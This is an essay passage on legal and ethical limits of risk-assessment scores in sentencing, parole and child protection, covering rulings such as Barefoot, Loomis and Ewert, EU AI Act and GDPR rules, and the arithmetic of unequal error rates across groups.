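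A one-way rule is harder to justify in child protection, where the cautious choice is less obvious. An investigation may save a child from serious harm, or it may put a family through a needless and distressing inquiry. Allegheny's workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. If they had been allowed only to add investigations, the county would have investigated all those families because of a computer error.

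## What the law allows and what justice requires

Louisiana treats a bad score as final, Spain treats its score as a minimum, and most American courts treat theirs as advice. Judges have rarely had to decide which of these rules is right. The people who brought the leading cases usually objected to any use of the forecast against them, and most lost.

### Four rulings on forecasts

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. A death sentence also required the jury to find that the killing was deliberate and that he would probably commit further violent crimes. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the state called two psychiatrists who had not examined Barefoot and who gave their opinions on a hypothetical man with his history. One of them, James Grigson, placed him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopaths and put the chance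 of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". Barefoot's four earlier convictions were all for non-violent offences. After an hour, the jury made both findings, which required a death sentence.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The majority reasoned that if jurors could forecast violence without help, it made little sense to bar psychiatrists from doing so. It added that a ban would cast doubt on other decisions that depend on forecasts, such as psychiatric detention. The American Psychiatric Association had told the court that about two in three long-term forecasts of violence were wrong. The majority replied that psychiatrists were not always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose bad testimony. Barefoot had called no expert at his trial, and Texas law offered poor defendants $500 for investigation and expert evidence.

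Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought jurors would be too impressed by a doctor's certainty to discount it. He also argued that statistics predict violence better than psychiatrists do and that anybody can apply them. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. *Their Futures So Full of Dread* (2024) describes the ruling as the court's most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

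Barefoot set a very low standard for accuracy. A year later, as Viljoen and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court allowed judges to detain adolescents before trial based on unaided forecasts, remarking that the relevant factors "cannot be readily codified". After Barefoot, it is hard to argue that the Constitution excludes an actuarial score merely because it is often wrong, so later defendants concentrated on other objections.

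Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The trial judge mentioned his high score on the LSI-R, which predicts reoffending of any kind, and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) because other evidence supported it. The court encouraged judges to use such scores, but only to supplement their own judgement. Judges could not treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating factor or use it to determine the length of a sentence, but they could consider it when deciding whether to suspend the sentence, what treatment to order and how to design probation.

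The LSI-R manual supports part of this distinction by warning that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". But suspending a sentence can keep someone out of prison altogether, so a score that affects that choice may matter more to the defendant than one that adds a few months. The rule also applies to scores that favour the defendant. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) reports that in a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, the court found no error when a judge disregarded a defendant's low score.

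The best-known case concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that Dressel and Farid compared with lay people. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violence. The report containing these ratings included a warning not to use them to decide whether he went to prison or how severe his sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

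In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three objections to his COMPAS score. He argued that he could not test a secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that it improperly took account of his sex. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighted the facts, but he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. The court accepted group data as long as the judge also considered other facts about the individual, and it accepted the use of sex because this made the forecasts more accurate.

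The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community. They must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge, among other things, that the weights are secret, that some studies have raised concerns about race and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that COMPAS's developer has said he did not design it for sentencing.

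In the fourth case, *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the prisoner won in part. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. The prison service assessed him with five tools, including the VRAG and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which were developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that the service had broken this law because it had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased but kept using them without researching whether they were, although such research was feasible.

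Two judges disagreed because they thought "information" meant facts such as age and criminal record, which the service only had to record correctly. All nine rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had not shown that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or were useless for assessing them. When nobody has checked whether a tool works, the outcome can depend on who has to prove it. The missing research helped Ewert under the statute, which put the duty on the prison service, but hurt him under the constitution, which required him to prove the harm.

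### European law and the American rules of evidence

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating a person through automated processing of personal data. For example, police may not use software to identify a man as a future attacker from his address, debts and number of children alone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so it probably would not stop a judge from using a tool to help assess somebody convicted of assault.

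The EU's AI Act classes many risk assessment tools as high-risk, including AI that law enforcement authorities use to forecast who will reoffend or become a victim, and AI that helps judges to assess facts and apply the law. The makers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and test its accuracy. Article 14 also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A score that a judge had to follow in every case would be hard to reconcile with that article.

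The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date for this group of systems to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on these duties in court will need to check which date applies. For high-risk systems that public authorities were already using, the Act sets a compliance deadline of August 2030.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the simplest tools. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The VRAG is hard to classify because its weights came from data, but a clerk can add up the points on paper. An HCR-20 assessment in which a psychologist makes every judgement involves no AI system.

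An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may reach further. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid this rule by having a person sign off on each score. The case concerned a bank that refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

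This test concerns how people use a score, whatever they call it. Spanish police resembled the bank in keeping VioGén's automatic rating in about 95% of cases, whereas Virginia's judges followed their score's recommendation less than half the time. An officer might reach the same view independently, so agreement alone doesn't prove reliance. A court would also want to know whether the officer had the time, information and authority to depart from the rating.

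When police or criminal courts process data to prevent or punish crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. It prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. The SCHUFA ruling interpreted the GDPR, but lawyers could ask courts to read the directive the same way. If Louisiana had such a rule, it would have to give prisoners like Calvin Alexander some way to bring their cases before a person.

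The United States has no federal equivalent. In 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary proposed Rule of Evidence 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. The committee took comments until February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. Even then, it would have little effect on the decisions discussed here, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not apply to bail or sentencing. Indiana's rules do not apply to sentencing either, which is why Malenchik could not use them to exclude his score.

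Courts' own rules on AI often cover generative AI, such as chatbots that draft text, and not tools like the PSA that add up points. California's rule, in force since September 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on how judges and staff use it.

American law leaves the most room for a binding score in parole, where prisoners have the fewest rights. *Assessing Risk* (2019) reports that states had made scores advisory at sentencing, and *Loomis* suggests that letting a score determine a sentence would violate due process. But the US Supreme Court held in 1979 that prisoners have no constitutional right to early release. A Louisiana prisoner who loses a parole hearing because of a score therefore has a weaker claim than Loomis had, though the score affected him much more.

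### Is "advisory only" a real limit?

At a later hearing, Loomis's judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the score had not been decisive. The judge may well have been right, but no one, including him, could check. People are poor at knowing what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has a motive to believe that the disputed evidence made no difference.

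The court's requirement of independent reasons is weaker than it sounds. Loomis's judge cited his criminal history and his record on supervision as well as COMPAS. But the COMPAS questionnaire already recorded that he had been arrested 12 times, charged four times while on probation and returned to custody at least five times while on parole. If those answers produced much of the high score, the judge was counting the same facts twice. A judge can nearly always satisfy the requirement this way, because the facts that raise a score usually also look like good reasons for a severe sentence.

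The limits also overlap with what the court allowed. A judge may not use COMPAS to determine whether an offender goes to prison, but may use it to help assess whether he can be supervised safely in the community. When the choice is between prison and probation, these are almost the same question. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction works as a definition, but it does not help a judge who has changed his mind because of the score.

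Secrecy makes an advisory score harder to use well. Suppose a judge learns that a defendant has started drinking heavily. To avoid counting the drinking twice, the judge needs to know whether the score already includes it. A judge using the PSA can look up the nine facts it uses and see that drinking is not one of them. A judge using COMPAS may know that substance abuse counts toward the score but not how much, and so can only guess how far to depart from it.

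Rules about giving reasons can also make an advisory score nearly binding. *Loomis* requires a judge to explain the sentence whether or not it is consistent with the score. Some systems require an explanation only when the decision-maker departs from the recommendation. Following the recommendation is then less work for a busy court, and Albright thinks a recommendation already protects judges from blame.

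That pressure can be useful. Most overrides in the probation studies made forecasts worse, so a rule that discouraged weak overrides would probably improve accuracy. But a state that imposes such a rule should call the score a default, because the rule gives it more force than other evidence. The state should also check how often judges depart from the score and whether they have time to write their reasons.

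If a score is purely advisory, a defendant's chance of benefiting from a low-risk rating can depend heavily on which courtroom he is in. *Assessing Risk* found that one Virginia judge gave alternative sentences to 7% of the defendants whom the state's score rated low risk, while another gave them to 85%. Some of this difference came from local shortages of treatment.

### Deserved limits

A court cannot work out a fair punishment from a forecast alone, even a perfect one. Many people think a sentence should reflect how serious the crime was and how much the offender was to blame. On this view, called retributivism, it is wrong to punish someone more because of what he may do later. Utilitarians think punishment is justified by the crime it prevents, so they treat risk as central.

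Norval Morris, an American legal scholar, proposed a compromise in 1974 that scholars call limiting retributivism. A court may not punish offenders more severely than they deserve, but it may consider risk when setting a sentence below that limit. According to *Assessing Risk*, most uses of risk assessment at sentencing follow this theory. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for American criminal law, applies it mainly in the offender's favour. It proposes that states develop tools to identify people who pose an unusually low risk, so that judges can shorten their sentences or keep them out of prison.

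Suppose two burglars are equally to blame and neither could deserve more than four years. A court gives the low-risk burglar two years and the high-risk one four. A retributivist might object that the high-risk burglar serves two extra years for crimes he has not committed and may never commit. Morris could reply that the high-risk burglar gets no more than he deserves, while the low-risk one gets mercy because locking him up longer would do little good.

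That reply is strongest if four years is the usual sentence. If courts usually give three, the forecast has added a year to the second man's sentence. A state may introduce a score to be merciful, but judges can treat the lack of a good score as a reason to be harsher, as they seem to have done in Virginia. Limiting retributivism allows this as long as the sentence stays below the limit. Anyone who thinks a forecast should only reduce punishment needs a stricter rule.

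The theory also needs a limit based on what the offender deserves. Loomis faced a legal maximum of 17 and a half years for fleeing an officer and taking a car, and received 11 years, split between prison and supervision. A legal maximum covers the worst version of a crime, so it may be far above what a particular offender deserves. If courts treat it as the deserved limit, a risk score can add years to a sentence without anyone asking whether the offender deserves them.

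Desert provides no such limit for people the state has not convicted. A defendant awaiting trial may be innocent, and Potenza was not guilty by reason of insanity. The state justifies detaining such people by the need to prevent harm, so the justification depends much more on the forecast. Protection must then come from other safeguards, such as a high standard of proof, regular reviews and a duty to try supervision before detention. It would be strange to accept a weaker forecast for detaining an unconvicted person than for lengthening a burglar's sentence.

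### Reasons a person can challenge

A person facing detention should be able to learn the reasons and challenge them. This can make the decision more accurate, because the defendant may know that an arrest in the file belongs to someone else. It also shows respect. A court that detains people without letting them answer its reasons treats them as dangers to be managed, even if it has assessed the danger correctly.

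Loomis could challenge the facts that went into his score but not the way COMPAS combined them. If COMPAS gave too much weight to old arrests, he could not show it. In an Iowa case, *State v. Guise*, which *Assessing Risk* quotes, a judge objected to giving courts conclusions about risk without statistics to put them in context. A public formula avoids much of this problem because anyone can see, for example, that a killing lowers the VRAG score and ask why.

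Companies reply that they must keep their formulas secret to stop competitors from copying them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose. A criminal court could similarly let a defence expert examine the formula under a duty of confidentiality. A state could also refuse to buy tools it cannot publish.

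Human judgement can be even harder to challenge. A lawyer can question a psychologist's high-risk rating on the HCR-20, as Potenza's lawyer did when he pointed out that the tool counts verbal threats as violence. But if she says one factor outweighed the others, the HCR-20 has no published weights to check her answer against. With unstructured judgement, the defence may not know which facts mattered. A judge can also write a careful explanation that leaves out the real reason. These problems are grounds for requiring reasons from everybody, and they give an open formula some advantage over an expert's impression.

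A right to challenge a tool is of limited use if it takes many years to exercise. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada* reports that Ewert's complaint took almost 20 years and that the prison service never completed a review it had promised. Hill and Wolfe write in *Ewert v. Canada* that the correctional system is so opaque that only cases like this one offer a glimpse of how it makes such decisions. Ewert won, but he did not get a new decision about his own risk. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a summary by the court's staff, explains that he would have to apply separately to challenge any decision the prison service had based on the tools.

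The ruling did lead to research. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* concluded that there was now enough evidence to use the Static-99R to forecast sexual reoffending by Indigenous people, but not enough for the similar Static-2002R. Neither finding concerns violence in general. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), Canada's prison watchdog recommended in its 2023–24 report that the service effectively communicate its progress on assessment research. Prisoners are badly placed to do such studies, so it is reasonable to expect an agency to test a tool on each large group it assesses before using it.

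### When errors fall unequally

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the most influential criticism of COMPAS, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Of the defendants who were not charged with a new crime, COMPAS wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were charged, it wrongly labelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. These figures cover crimes of any kind, including minor ones such as driving with an expired licence.

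The article calls the violence score "remarkably unreliable", reporting that only 20% of those predicted to commit a violent crime did so. That overstates the case, because 11% of defendants in Lin and colleagues' data from the same county were rearrested for violence, so 20% suggests a weak tool but not a useless one. The racial finding is more troubling, because Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to be rated at higher risk of violence, even after the analysis adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and sex.

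Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed ProPublica's analysis, arguing mainly that a high score meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labelled higher risk reoffended. The two sides were judging the same predictions by different definitions of fairness.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues soon proved that such definitions conflict, as did Alexandra Chouldechova separately. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and violence is twice as common in the first group.

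| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be violent | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and violent | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged but not violent | 180 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are violent | 40% | 40% |
| Share of violent people missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of peaceful people wrongly flagged | 22.5% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of violent people. Yet a peaceful person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The reason is arithmetic. The share of peaceful people wrongly flagged equals

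odds of violence in the group × odds that a flag is wrong × share of violent people flagged.

For Group A, this is 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.6, or 22.5%. For Group B, the first number is 0.11, so the result is 10%. If the other two numbers are the same for both groups, the results can be equal only when the groups have the same base rate or the tool never flags a peaceful person.

The tool's makers could equalise the last row but would have to give up equality somewhere else. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of peaceful people in each group and still caught 60% of the violent ones, 60% of flagged people in Group A would be violent, compared with 40% in Group B. A court that detained everyone flagged would then detain people in Group B on weaker evidence. Using a different cut-off for each race would also treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which American constitutional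 law would probably forbid.

The proof does not justify every gap. It takes the base rates as given, but courts usually measure them by arrests. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, policing causes part of the recorded gap, and a tool can look well calibrated while reproducing it. This is probably a bigger problem for drug offences, which police have to look for, than for serious assaults, which victims often report. That difference is another reason to forecast violence separately from other arrests. A tool can also work worse for one group because its makers had too little data about that group, which was Ewert's complaint. Better research can reduce that unfairness.

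Which error matters most depends on how the score is used. If a flag leads to detention, people wrongly flagged lose their freedom, so a gap in the last row of the table is a serious injustice. The greater harm falls on women the tool should have flagged but didn't when a flag leads to police protection. A court therefore needs to know what it will do with the result before it can sensibly choose a measure of fairness.

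Errors would still be unequal without scores, because the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no forecast, including a judge's, and judges can add their own biases. In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Researchers could detect this partly because they had the score to compare the sentences with. But a biased score that binds every judge in a state repeats the same error throughout the state, whereas different judges may make different mistakes. The fair test is to compare the decisions people make with the score to those they would make without it, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did in their study of Allegheny County.

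### Who answers for the decision

When the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard Loomis's case, the judges repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get". She agreed with the result but wanted trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record whenever they considered it. That record would show whether the judge understood the evidence and give a higher court something to review.

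Her proposal addresses the real danger that everyone involved in an unjust decision can blame someone else. A company designs the tool, an agency chooses the cut-off, an officer enters the facts and a judge signs the order. The judge can blame the score, and the company can reply, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplied a number. One remedy is to hold the state liable, as Spanish courts did after it failed to protect a woman whom VioGén had rated at negligible risk.

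Judges cannot check every calculation or repeat the research behind a tool, so responsibility should be divided. The makers should answer for the tool's accuracy, the agency for testing it locally and the officer for the facts. Whoever sets the cut-off should have to defend the number of people who will be wrongly detained as a result. The judge remains responsible for deciding whether the evidence justifies the particular order, and needs the power to refuse the order to do so.

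A supporter of binding scores could reply that judges are not very accountable anyway. In Potenza's case, the appeals court asked only whether the trial judge's finding was plausible, whereas legislators who make a score binding take a public position that voters can reject. That is a fair point about the policy as a whole, but it does little for the individual prisoner. Calvin Alexander could not ask the legislature to consider his blindness, and the parole board, which could have considered it, no longer had the power to hear his case.
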